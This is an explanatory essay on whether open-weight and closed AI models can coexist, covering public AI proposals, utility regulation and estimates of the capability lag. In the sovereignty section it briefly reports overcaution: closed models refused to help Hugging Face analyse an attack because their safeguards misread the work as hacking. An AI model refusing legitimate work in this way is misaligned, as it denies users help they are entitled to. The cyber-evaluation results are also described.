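In *Six Reasons I Think Open AI Models Will Win*, Ben Lorica (2026), who admits to a bias towards open source, recalls watching Linux displace Solaris, Sun Microsystems' proprietary operating system. Closed operating systems survived as a category, since Windows and macOS are still sold, but that did not help Sun. The precedent is similarly better evidence that closed AI in general can last than that any particular developer can. Google can lose money on models for years and still have its other businesses. A company that mainly sells access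 to models may, as Taboga warns, see its margins shrink before it has built anything else to protect them.

The fourth reason also implies that frontier training could lose funding. Microsoft can profit from hosting Linux without paying for most of its development. A cloud company that can profit from free models in the same way has less reason to pay for an expensive closed one.

### Lambert's permanent catch-up

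Nathan Lambert's case for coexistence depends on the best closed models continuing to gain new abilities. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) writes that every four to six months a new open-weight model convinces people that open models are about to catch up, and each time he finds the excitement overdone. The best closed models make new kinds of work possible, and people pay a high price for them. The cost falls dramatically when an open model can do the same work, but by then the closed models can do something else worth paying for.

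In February, Lambert thought by far the most likely outcome was that open models would remain six to nine months behind closed ones. After K3 came out, he shortened his estimate of the gap to perhaps three to five months, but still expected American companies to make the best models.

The argument depends on whether customers keep paying much more for the best model, as Lambert acknowledged on Interconnects in June. He considers coding agents the first large market where they clearly do. People who rely on an agent for their work can see that they get more done, and he would pay $2,000 a month for the tools. He is not a typical customer, and he concedes that many companies are pushing agents on employees who gain little from them.

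In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis found that K3, an open model, could score higher than the closed Claude Fable 5 on their selection of benchmarks. They still preferred Fable for their daily work, which they put down partly to Anthropic's products and partly to the difference between benchmarks and real work. Their preference supports Taboga's argument as much as Lambert's, because they were paying partly for the tools.

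Lambert expects the two kinds of model to end up in different markets. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic will each be worth between $2 trillion and $10 trillion in five to ten years, in an oligopoly like today's cloud market. Open models would create even more value in total, but hosts, toolmakers and other companies would share it, and competition would keep prices low. A typical customer would find an open model that handles one repetitive job well enough, set it up and leave it alone.

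The same customer can also use both open and closed models. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, Lambert suggests that a closed agent could hand routine parts of a job to small, specialised open models, which might do them ten times faster and at a hundredth of the cost. Nvidia also expects businesses to combine models in this way. In the company's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*, Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, says: "Proprietary versus open is not a thing. It’s proprietary and open." Nvidia sells chips to both sides, so Huang had a commercial interest in saying this.

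Lambert and Thompson disagree about how closed developers will make money. Thompson expects them to cut prices once they have enough chips, and to win the cheap tasks as well as the difficult ones. That could make the large open market that Lambert predicts a good deal smaller. Lambert expects closed developers to protect their best models by giving outside software later or more limited access to them, and to concentrate on high-margin uses. They would then depend more on a limited number of customers who need the newest model.

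Depending on those customers has ended badly in other industries. *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, a blog essay from March 2026, compares open-weight models to the small steel mills that entered the American market in the mid-1960s. These mills began with rebar, the cheap steel bars that reinforce concrete. Nucor built its first mill for $6 million, when a comparable traditional plant cost at least $500 million. Companies such as U.S. Steel gave up rebar and focused on higher-margin products, which raised their average profitability for a while. But the small mills then moved into one higher-margin segment after another.

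Lambert would have to answer that steelmakers had a limited number of better products to retreat to, whereas new ones keep appearing in AI. Coding agents, for instance, barely existed as a market before 2025. The comparison is still a useful warning, because a closed developer that leaves routine work to others could look increasingly healthy until new tasks stop appearing.

The cycle may also be getting shorter. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three periods, each of which began when a closed developer made a large advance, and find that open models caught up about twice as fast in each period as in the one before. Three periods are too few to show that this pattern will continue, but if it did, closed developers would need to find new valuable tasks more and more often to earn the same income.

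### Will open developers keep finding money?

Coexistence also requires someone to keep paying for open models, and Lambert is less confident about that. He wrote in March that very few businesses had a real financial reason to build them. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he expected China's open-weight developers to run short of money before the closed ones, possibly by the end of the year. He thought the effects would show in their models three to nine months later, so strong Chinese releases in the autumn don't yet prove him wrong.

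The evidence since then has been mixed. After Huang resigned from Nvidia in November, Lambert thought that the company's generous funding for open models would very likely end. Two weeks later, on 1 December, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model that he placed about six months behind the closed frontier. That was closer than American open models had usually been. Amazon's licence includes a revenue share, and Lambert said it was crucial to find out whether such licences bring in money. For now, open models near the frontier depend on companies whose reasons for funding them can change from month to month.

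### If most tasks stop needing the best model

Lorica argues that open models only need to be good enough, and that closed models' lead of about four months matters little when a cheaper model can already do the job. Mozilla's analysis of tests by the research group METR gives this some support. METR measures tasks by how long they take a person, and Mozilla finds that either kind of model can handle tasks of under eight hours. Such tasks make up a great deal of office work. However, the underlying measure is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, so a business that needs the right answer nearly every time may still want the better model. Lambert has also found closed models more robust than open ones with similar scores.

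A lead over open models is worth little if few customers need what the leading model can do. The invented developer from the previous section spent $6 billion on training and earned a margin of $2 billion a month until an open model caught up. Suppose three-quarters of that margin came from work that an older model could do just as well, and those customers switch to cheap open models straight away. The developer's margin falls to $0.5 billion a month. If its lead lasts four months and it earns nothing after that, it makes back only $2 billion of its training costs and loses $4 billion. It would need a lead of a full year to break even.

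The developer could charge the remaining customers more, but with a four-month lead it would have to earn three times as much from them. Thompson's solution would be to keep the routine work by doing it more cheaply than anyone else, and Taboga's would be to make money from tools and contracts. Lambert suggests that if extra intelligence stopped being useful, developers would compete on speed or energy use. Any of these might keep the company in business, but none gives it much reason to spend billions on a more capable model, so it could still lose its lead.

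Open developers would have trouble too. A customer who keeps the same model indefinitely has no use for the next release, and usually pays a host, not the company that trained the model. If most customers did this, hosts and toolmakers could do well while open and closed developers struggled to pay for training.

This matters because some tasks still need better models. Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens* lists drug discovery among the valuable areas that Lambert expects closed models to dominate. A better model might find a drug that millions of people need, but the few companies that want to buy that model might be unable to cover its cost once everyone else had settled for something cheaper.

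## The case for building AI as public infrastructure

A model that could find a much-needed drug, but that too few companies would pay for, is a clear case for public funding. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) reports that supporters of public AI make this argument and two others: a handful of companies dominate the industry, and many governments do not want to depend on foreign companies. All nine governments in the study were building or planning some public AI infrastructure by May 2025, more than a year before Kimi K3. But people who call for public AI can mean at least four different things.

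### Four proposals that share a word

| Proposal | What it involves | Does it need open weights? | Is there room for closed frontier companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freely shared weights | Anyone may download the model | Yes, by definition | Yes, if they can still earn enough |
| A public option | A state or non-profit service runs beside private ones | No, but they make it much cheaper | Yes |
| Utility regulation | Private companies supply AI under special rules on access, prices or ownership | No | Yes, within those rules |
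| State provision | The state supplies AI in place of a market | No | No, except perhaps as contractors |

Freely shared weights are a public good in the economist's sense, and a private company can supply them without any public body, as Moonshot did in July. With a public option, the public sector funds and runs a service while private companies continue to sell theirs. Sitaraman and Parek cite Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure, a computing system open to both public researchers and businesses. Utility regulation leaves the service to private companies but restricts whom they may turn away, what they may charge or what else they may own.

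State provision has the least to do with open weights. A government that took over frontier AI because it thought the technology dangerous would probably keep the weights secret. Ball predicts a move straight from the first row of the table to the last, but a government that wanted to step in could choose a public option or regulation instead.

Definitions of "public AI" vary, even within one author's work. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) included both public provision and utility-style regulation. A year later, Sitaraman and Parek left regulation out. They also excluded open-source projects without government backing, because governments do not direct them. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, asks for public access, public accountability and "permanent public goods". A government chatbot with secret weights could meet Sitaraman and Parek's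 definition, but it would hardly be permanent, because a later government could switch it off and leave nobody with a copy.

### Why weights are not enough

In a 2025 paper, Tan and colleagues warned machine-learning researchers not to confuse open source with a public good. Somebody has to keep paying for inference, and research funders sometimes pay for training but rarely for inference. One exception is the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States, which lets researchers examine and alter the workings of open-weight models without hosting them.

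A useful service also needs upkeep, for which closed companies can use the tools and usage data that Taboga describes. When many hosts run the same open model, each has its own record of what people asked and which answers they preferred, so nobody can easily pool the records to train a better version.

Companies can also stop publishing their models. In May 2025, users were downloading one of Meta's small Llama models 6 million times a month, compared with 900,000 for Pythia, from the non-profit EleutherAI, and 29,000 for a comparable Olmo model. Tan and colleagues conclude that the most popular open models depend on well-funded companies, and note that Meta could end its releases or tighten its licence at any time.

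Meta has since retreated from open releases. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* says the company has "clammed up" and that it opened Llama 2 only after weekly debates among its leaders. Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation reports in the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026) that a similar scare over Nvidia eased when Jensen Huang returned to the company. Other companies, including Moonshot and Amazon, have so far filled the gap Meta left. The models Meta already published still work, so its retreat mainly affects people who were counting on the next one.

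Tan and colleagues propose four principles.

1. Public support. Public money pays for inference, deployment, later training and the use of feedback to improve models, as well as for the first training run.
2. Public access. Researchers in poorer countries, civic technologists and local communities can build, adapt and use competitive models.
3. Public governance. Institutions accountable to the public host and maintain the models. These can be universities, national laboratories and non-profits as well as governments.
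4. Private commitments. Governments encourage or require companies to make commitments on openness, safety and community control.

This proposal is mostly a public option, and Tan and colleagues say they do not want to replace private laboratories. The fourth principle could still replace them, depending on how governments apply it. A company can accept a voluntary promise to publish its older models, but a law requiring it to publish every model would end closed frontier development.

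The principle of public access is expensive to meet because it calls for competitive models, and someone has to keep training new ones year after year. Tan and colleagues point to proposals for an "Airbus for AI" and a "CERN for AI", in which several countries would share the work. The Airbus version would combine national bodies, each organised as a public utility.

### Markets that work and states that don't

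One objection is that the market already provides good AI cheaply or for nothing. Tan and colleagues reply that access is different from control. A company can withdraw a chatbot or change how it behaves, and outsiders cannot inspect it. They also say that public projects can serve people whom companies neglect, citing GPT-SW3, which a Swedish team trained because ChatGPT was poor at Swedish and other Nordic languages. The point about control is stronger, since a company that wants Swedish customers has reason to improve its Swedish.

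A related objection is that private hosts already run open models at affordable prices. Supporters of a public service reply that this arrangement is fragile and that public money should underwrite it. Gladstein reports that Nvidia has acquired Hugging Face, so a chipmaker now owns the main site for sharing open models. If Nvidia restricted the files, users could move them elsewhere, but the service would be harder to replace. Tan and colleagues concede that Meta and other companies would benefit if the public paid for inference, because cheaper inference leaves more profit for companies that sell finished applications. The people running a public service would therefore have to decide which users deserved the subsidy.

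Tan and colleagues give a weaker answer to the objection that public projects are slow, wasteful and easy for special interests to capture. They cite GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope as public achievements, and the physics laboratory CERN as an institution that resists capture. These examples show that governments can do difficult technical work, but they are hand-picked successes, and Hubble, unlike a public AI model, did not have to compete with companies releasing better versions every few months. Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure, complains in *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024) that government-minded papers on the subject often rest on ideas six months out of date, which he calls an eternity in the industry.

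Early public AI programmes have had some of the predicted problems. Sitaraman and Parek note that Britain cut funding after its 2024 election. India's programme gives computing contracts to the lowest bidders first, raising fears that they will supply old chips. In the United States, the pilot of a national research resource relied mainly on donations from AI companies and others, and critics worry that it will strengthen the dominant cloud providers.

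Open weights can help a public AI service keep up with new models. A service that only runs models, rather than training them, can switch whenever someone publishes a better one, so it doesn't have to compete to build the best model itself. However, it is limited to what other developers choose to release.

### Which layers of AI look like utilities

Regulation appeals to people who doubt that a government could run AI well. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) compares AI models to electric infrastructure, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he sees intelligence becoming a utility like electricity or water. Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, tries to define the idea precisely in *AI as a Public Utility* (2026).

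Public utility law once covered railways, telephones, banks, grain elevators, slaughterhouses and the blacksmiths who shod horses. Nobody applied a fixed test, but Sitaraman finds that these businesses shared several features. Other businesses depended on them. They sold services, which customers cannot trade as they can goods, and this gave the providers power. Competition was weak, for example because one or a few firms could serve the whole market most efficiently, because a network became more valuable as more people joined, or because customers found it hard to switch.

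Sitaraman then asks which layers of AI need regulation and which legal tools suit each. The table combines proposals from Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) with later work by Sitaraman's colleagues at Vanderbilt.

| Layer | What it includes | Proposed tools |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chips and the machines that make them | Subsidies that help new suppliers as well as dominant ones |
| Cloud | Data centres, servers and networks | Separation from the model business, or equal treatment of customers; public options |
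| Models | Training data, models and the sites that host them | Equal treatment of customers |
| Applications | Products such as ChatGPT | Rules against harmful conduct, plus more competition in the layers below |

The case is strongest for the cloud. Ramzanali (2025), in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at roughly two-thirds of the cloud market. All three also have interests in AI models, so they could give their own models or partners the best access to scarce chips. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest barring cloud companies from the layers above, such as AI models. The Hepburn Act of 1906 similarly stopped American railways from carrying goods from companies in which they had a stake. Such a ban is fairly easy to enforce, because a regulator only has to check whether a company owns a forbidden business. Equal-treatment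 rules, a milder alternative, would let a company keep both businesses but require a regulator to check how it behaves.

This idea has now reached Congress. In early December, Saxena (2026) reported in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* on Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan to separate the two businesses, which also includes federal charters and safety testing. The plan is modeled on the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banking from investment banking. Amazon and Google both sell cloud computing and publish open-weight models. If a strict split made them choose between the two, open-weight models could lose two of the companies that pay for them.

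For the model layer, Vanderbilt proposes a neutrality rule. A company that sells outside access to its model could not unreasonably discriminate between similar customers in access, speed, price or quality. The rule would not stop a company from keeping a model entirely to itself. Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends Net Neutrality for AI* describes the case of Windsurf, a coding tool that relied on Claude. Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf.

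The argument for the rule rests on market power. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* quotes an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google earn 40%, 27% and 21% of the revenue from this kind of access. On OpenRouter, however, the leading American closed models had less than a quarter of the traffic by July. OpenRouter's users are not typical, because they chose a marketplace designed for switching between models, but the figure suggests that some customers can leave.

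Open weights make it easier for customers to leave a model provider. In Sitaraman's terms, a closed model is a service, whereas published weights are closer to a good that the customer can keep. If Windsurf had built its tool around K3, it could have moved to another host or bought chips to run the model itself. Strong open models therefore weaken the case for regulating model companies as utilities, but they do much less to reduce concentration in chips and cloud computing.

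Narechania and Sitaraman make this last point as part of a wider attack on the "false promise" of open-source competition. They write that any open model will depend on a few large technology companies for computing power, and that those companies can favour their own products. Amazon did this in 2019, when it launched a service based on the open-source database MongoDB to compete with it. K3's licence terms for large hosts are one defence against this.

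They were less successful in predicting that open models might quickly fall behind, as the gap was only a few months by 2026. Their claim that Linux failed to challenge Windows and Apple's systems at scale is true of desktop computers but not of phones or the cloud.

Regulators could have trouble applying old laws to a new industry. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* observes that no one has successfully extended public utility law to a new industry in decades. In Europe, de Streel (2026) finds that the EU's laws on large online platforms share several core features with utility regulation, although lawmakers did not design them as utility regulation. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create a new expert agency. They argue that the United States never properly regulated the data, cloud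 and app markets on which AI depends, and that quick fixes for AI will add to the problem.

Utility law could also help fund training. Sitaraman lists preventing "destructive competition" among its traditional goals. Such competition can occur when rivals with high fixed costs cut prices until none of them can afford to maintain the service. A regulator can respond by limiting entry and setting prices that cover the full cost. With open weights, this would fail unless the regulator also banned unlicensed hosts, because any host could download the model and undercut the official price.

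A levy on hosts would avoid that. Tan and colleagues compare AI to a lighthouse paid for by "light dues" on shipowners, and wonder who would collect the dues. The invented developer from the earlier sections spent $6 billion on a model that sold for a year, so its hosts would together have to pay $500 million a month to cover the cost. K3's licence and the revenue share in Amazon's Ergo licence are private attempts to collect similar payments. A public levy could apply to every host in a country, but officials would have to choose which training runs to reward, and foreign hosts might escape it.

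### Openness, ownership and sovereignty

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to start his own AI company, also sees AI as infrastructure, but he wants it to be open. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition with more than 200 members, quotes him as saying that foundation models need to be open because AI is "fast becoming part of the common infrastructure."

Comparing AI to infrastructure doesn't by itself show that models should be open, since a power grid is also common infrastructure and can have a single private owner supervised by a regulator. LeCun gave a further reason in a 2026 speech at the United Nations, which Belshaw transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026). He said that people increasingly get their information through AI assistants and that no AI system is free of bias. Equal access to two or three closed models would still leave everyone with the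 same few sets of biases. He wants a wide choice of assistants for the same reason that societies need a varied press. Since most countries cannot train a leading model alone, he thinks the only way to get that variety is to let them adapt shared open ones.

LeCun proposes to spread the cost of training through Project Tapestry. Each participant would train on its own data, with its own computers if it has them, and send the others only the resulting changes to the weights. The combined changes would produce a global model that anyone could adapt. If this worked at the frontier, participants could share the single large cost that makes training a model so different from writing Linux. When LeCun spoke, the project had held a workshop in Paris and attracted participants from more than ten countries, but he reported no results from a trained model.

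LeCun also told the United Nations that open platforms were "inevitable" because of market demand. He said that proprietary internet servers lost out in the early 2000s to ordinary hardware running open-source software. On this view, AI could become open infrastructure without becoming state infrastructure. He still asked governments to speed the shift by giving their universities and companies incentives to take part.

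The sovereignty argument concerns who can withdraw the technology. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), whose author works for the open-model developer Reflection, compares using a closed model to renting and using an open one to owning. A supplier can change the terms at a bad moment. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack, closed models refused because their safeguards misclassified the work as hacking. *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty* (Srinivasan, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a whole country, arguing that India must be one that "cannot be switched off" but does not have to win the model race.

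Owning the weights protects a country from losing the model, but the country can still lose access to chips. The designers of Dawn, a British public supercomputer, chose Intel's chips partly to avoid being tied to Nvidia's software. That made them less dependent on Nvidia but not on the United States, since Intel is also American. A downloaded model also gradually goes out of date, and if its foreign developer stops publishing, there will be no newer version to replace it.

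The Forum article concedes that the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and recommends that countries develop their own. Sinha's *How to Build a Sovereign AI Stack* argues that no economy can achieve sovereignty alone, and proposes that coalitions of countries open the model layer together. Under either proposal, countries that want to own their AI would have to help fund its training.

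A government's independence can also conflict with its citizens' independence. Gladstein wants activists to run open models on their own machines, because companies that operate closed models may have to give users' questions to the authorities. A state-run service could be worse, since the authorities would already have the questions. The pooled usage data that Tan and colleagues want for improving public models would carry the same risk. Yet Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are too weak for the personal agents activists need, so activists who cannot afford better hardware are among the people public computing power is supposed to help.

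### What China means by a public good

Ball said that China was proposing exactly the state-provided AI he predicted. Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does at least call AI "an international public good that benefits mankind".

On 17 July 2026, the same day as Ball's posts, Xi Jinping urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" in his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (2026). He also said that China was committed to providing "international public goods relating to AI".

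His examples were mostly diplomatic, including a United Nations resolution on helping countries develop AI skills and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a new body based in Shanghai. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes and seminars over five years, cooperation centres with several regional organisations, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. He did not promise to keep publishing the weights of Chinese models or propose that states replace AI companies. At home, he credited "interplay between an efficient market and a well-functioning government".

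China's practice fits Ball's description better than Xi's speech does. Sitaraman and Parek call it "state-corporate fusion", because public bodies supply venture capital to AI start-ups, own stakes in them and influence what they build. But these companies, including Moonshot, still charge customers for their services.

*China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) presents Xi's speech as an effort to challenge American dominance. That aim would give the Chinese government a good reason to support open models for now, but it is a poor guarantee for anyone planning to build public services on them. If the models stopped serving that aim, or became valuable enough to keep closed, the government could stop encouraging open release without breaking any promise Xi made.

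### Does open release lead to public infrastructure?

There is little evidence yet that open release causes governments to build AI infrastructure. The governments that Sitaraman and Parek studied had started before K3 was released, and their concerns about concentrated markets and foreign suppliers are, if anything, more pressing when the best models are closed. Windsurf's loss of Claude is a better argument for regulation than the release of K3. Open weights could reduce the demand for public action by giving dissatisfied customers an alternative. Governments could still come to provide AI later by Ball's route, if open models made frontier training unprofitable and governments decided to replace the lost investment.

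Open release makes a public option much easier. A university or ministry can download a model instead of paying to train one, and can adapt it without asking a supplier. Open release isn't necessary, though, because a public body can also train its own model or buy access to a closed one. Regulating private providers doesn't require open weights either.

Tan and colleagues are right that wide access depends on public support, at least for people who cannot pay a commercial host or buy hardware. Releasing weights has not depended on public support so far, since private companies have published most of the strongest open models. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*, warns that people who agree on open weights may want them for different reasons. The free software movement set out to give computer users freedom, but in his account it mostly freed developers.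 Unless someone pays to run the models for schools and clinics, open weights could likewise mostly help hosting companies and software firms.

A public service that runs other developers' models would depend on open release more than open release depends on it. If those developers stopped releasing weights, the service would have to keep using the last model it had, buy access to a closed one or pay to train a new one. Training would give it the most independence but require a much larger and longer commitment than buying chips to run somebody else's model.

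## How far behind open-weight models are

The lag between open-weight and closed models determines how out of date a public service running downloaded models would be. It also determines whether closed models are staying ahead, which is the first condition for coexistence. Estimates from 2026 range from about two months to about ten, mostly because people use different tests and count from different dates.

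### Measuring a lag

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measures an open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first matched or exceeded its score to the day the open model's weights became public.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. It scored about as well as Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed. The lag grows by a day every day and drops only when someone publishes better weights.

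| Date in 2026 | Best open-weight model | When a closed model first reached its level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July | Kimi K3 | 23 April | 95 days |
| 3 November | Kimi K3 | 23 April | 194 days |
| 4 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1 September | 64 days |
| 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1 September | 93 days |

The figure for 3 November is calculated on the assumption that no other open model had overtaken K3 by then. If so, the lag averaged about 145 days between the two Moonshot releases, 50% longer than on the day K3 came out. The lag is at its lowest on release day, so figures from that day understate the average.

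Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out on 1 December. It did not reduce the overall lag, because K3.1 Pro was already better, but it was the best American open model. Customers who could not use Chinese models were therefore about six months behind, compared with about three for those who could.

The lag also doesn't show how much better the newest closed model is. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the index Raschka used and K3.1 Pro scored 337. K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the lag would have been the same if Fable 5.2 had scored 500. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a similar example from June, when the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a different index. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, but by June the best closed model scored 60.

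A closed developer wants to know how long its own model will go unmatched (L in the earlier formula), but nobody can measure that until an open model catches up. On Raschka's figures, K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 after 64 days. It passed Fable 5, which came out in June, on the same day, so Fable 5 went unmatched for at most 148 days. Two models from the same developer therefore had very different amounts of time to earn back their costs.

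### One scale for many tests

Measuring a lag over several years requires a scale that works for both old and new models. Such a scale is hard to build because most benchmarks become too easy within years or even months, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains. A model from 2024 and one from 2026 may have few useful tests in common. To solve this, the paper estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, on a single numerical scale.

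The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, does something similar with a technique from exam research called item response theory. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is one unit higher succeeds about 73% of the time. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Two models can take mostly different tests and still be placed on the same scale, as long as other models' results link those tests. Artificial Analysis also uses item response theory for its Progress Index, the source of Raschka's figures.

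The formula gives each model a single ability score. A model that is excellent at mathematics but poor at long programming jobs gets a score in between, so its lag on either kind of work may be quite different from its overall lag.

### The main estimates

Besides Raschka and Mozilla, Epoch AI publishes a general estimate of the lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch's separate figure for hacking skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured hacking skills, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. CAISI has estimated the general lag of individual Chinese models.

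| Estimate | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Progress Index on 3 December 2026 | About 3 months, or 6 for the best American open model |
| Epoch AI, general | Many benchmarks combined, averaged over every day from January to late May 2026 | About 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of the tasks that models can finish, from METR's data | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, cyber | Short hacking tasks and simulated network attacks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
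| Barry, cyber | Epoch's index of hacking benchmarks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, general | Five subject areas, including non-public tests, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 | About 8 months |

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag depends on a generous rule for when an open model has caught up. To allow for chance in the scores, Epoch recalculates its index many times from random samples of the test results. It counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag grows to six months.

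Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month lag is based on METR's measure of how long a task a model can manage. For closed models, Mozilla finds that this length doubles about every 5.5 months, so in 4.4 months it grows by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74. When the best closed model can manage a twelve-hour task, the best open one can therefore manage a task of about seven hours. Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction of METR's method, so the estimate may not be accurate to a tenth of a month.

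The choice of starting date can affect the measured lag as much as the choice of test. In Epoch's data, the open model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6 is more than eight months behind if the count starts at GPT-5, which it narrowly beat, but only five months behind if it starts at Gemini 3 Pro, which it had not yet matched. Raschka's rule counts from the first closed model to reach the open model's score, which tends to give the shorter lag. AISI and CAISI usually count from the release of a closed model of similar ability, so their figures can be longer even if everyone agrees on the scores.

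### Why the figures differ

Estimates of the gap still vary largely because the tests differ, as the results for GLM-5.2 show. Z.ai released this model on 16 June 2026, and several groups tested it.

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it no more than two months behind. On the Artificial Analysis index, it was 3.4 months behind. AISI found it comparable on short hacking tasks to Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports the same result for hacking but finds the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On AISI's longest hacking exercises, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

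#### Tests that developers can train for

Developers can train a model on problems similar to those in a public benchmark, which raises its score faster than the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, possibly because open-model developers put more effort into public scores. It warns that its estimate of the lag may be too short for this reason.

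By DeepSeek's own figures, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models that were about two months old, but CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. It scored 97% on a public set of mathematics problems, against 92% for Opus 4.6. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

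The same pattern appears across a wider range of models. In the first half of 2026, open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones.

Secrecy may not account for the whole difference. To protect private questions, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Hosting does not explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro itself and reproduced one of the developer's published scores to check the setup. But open models may be weaker at long practical jobs, whether or not the questions are public. PortBench is a different kind of task from a mathematics problem, and DeepSeek V4 Pro also did poorly on a public set of hacking challenges, scoring 32% against 46% for Opus 4.6.

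#### Skills that a general index leaves out

Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier on Raschka's general measure, but much further behind at hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, but the strongest models did so in about 20 cases.

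These results come from a small set of tests, and K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The testers also switched off some safeguards on the closed models to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers would have had those safeguards on, so K3 was closer to the closed models as customers could use them than to the models as tested.

Epoch AI bases its cyber index on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build a working attack on a software weakness. AISI's estimate covers a broader range of skills, with tests ranging from 70 short tasks to the long simulations. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and because a model that gets stuck may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan through. AISI also thinks its setup slightly underestimates open models.

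Open models also have a longer lag in some skills other than hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that they were about seven months behind in September on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. When Mozilla compared how well models find several facts scattered through a very long text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%. In professional office work, Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which under the usual Elo formula means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time.

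On other work, open models may not lag at all. At launch, K3 took first place in a public website-building contest in which developers vote without knowing which model made which page. Open models may therefore have caught up for a company that wants a website, but not for one that wants a long contract analysed.

The lag also depends on hardware, because many customers cannot run the best open model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. Someone who wants to run everything at home will probably face a lag closer to a year than to Raschka's three months.

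#### Models that nobody can buy yet

All the general estimates compare open models with publicly available closed ones, so they leave out models that closed developers have built but not released. Counting them could make the lag much longer. Cloutier and colleagues suppose that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, 114 days before it released Fable 5. If Mythos was already as capable as Fable 5, Ergo's lag at release would rise from 175 days to 289. The 175-day figure is still the right one for a customer choosing between products.

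### Is the lag shrinking?

*Prediction* (Dborin, June 2026) plotted how far open models lagged behind the best closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been falling since about the summer of 2024. If it continued along a straight line drawn through the points, an open model would match the best closed one around 3 December 2026.

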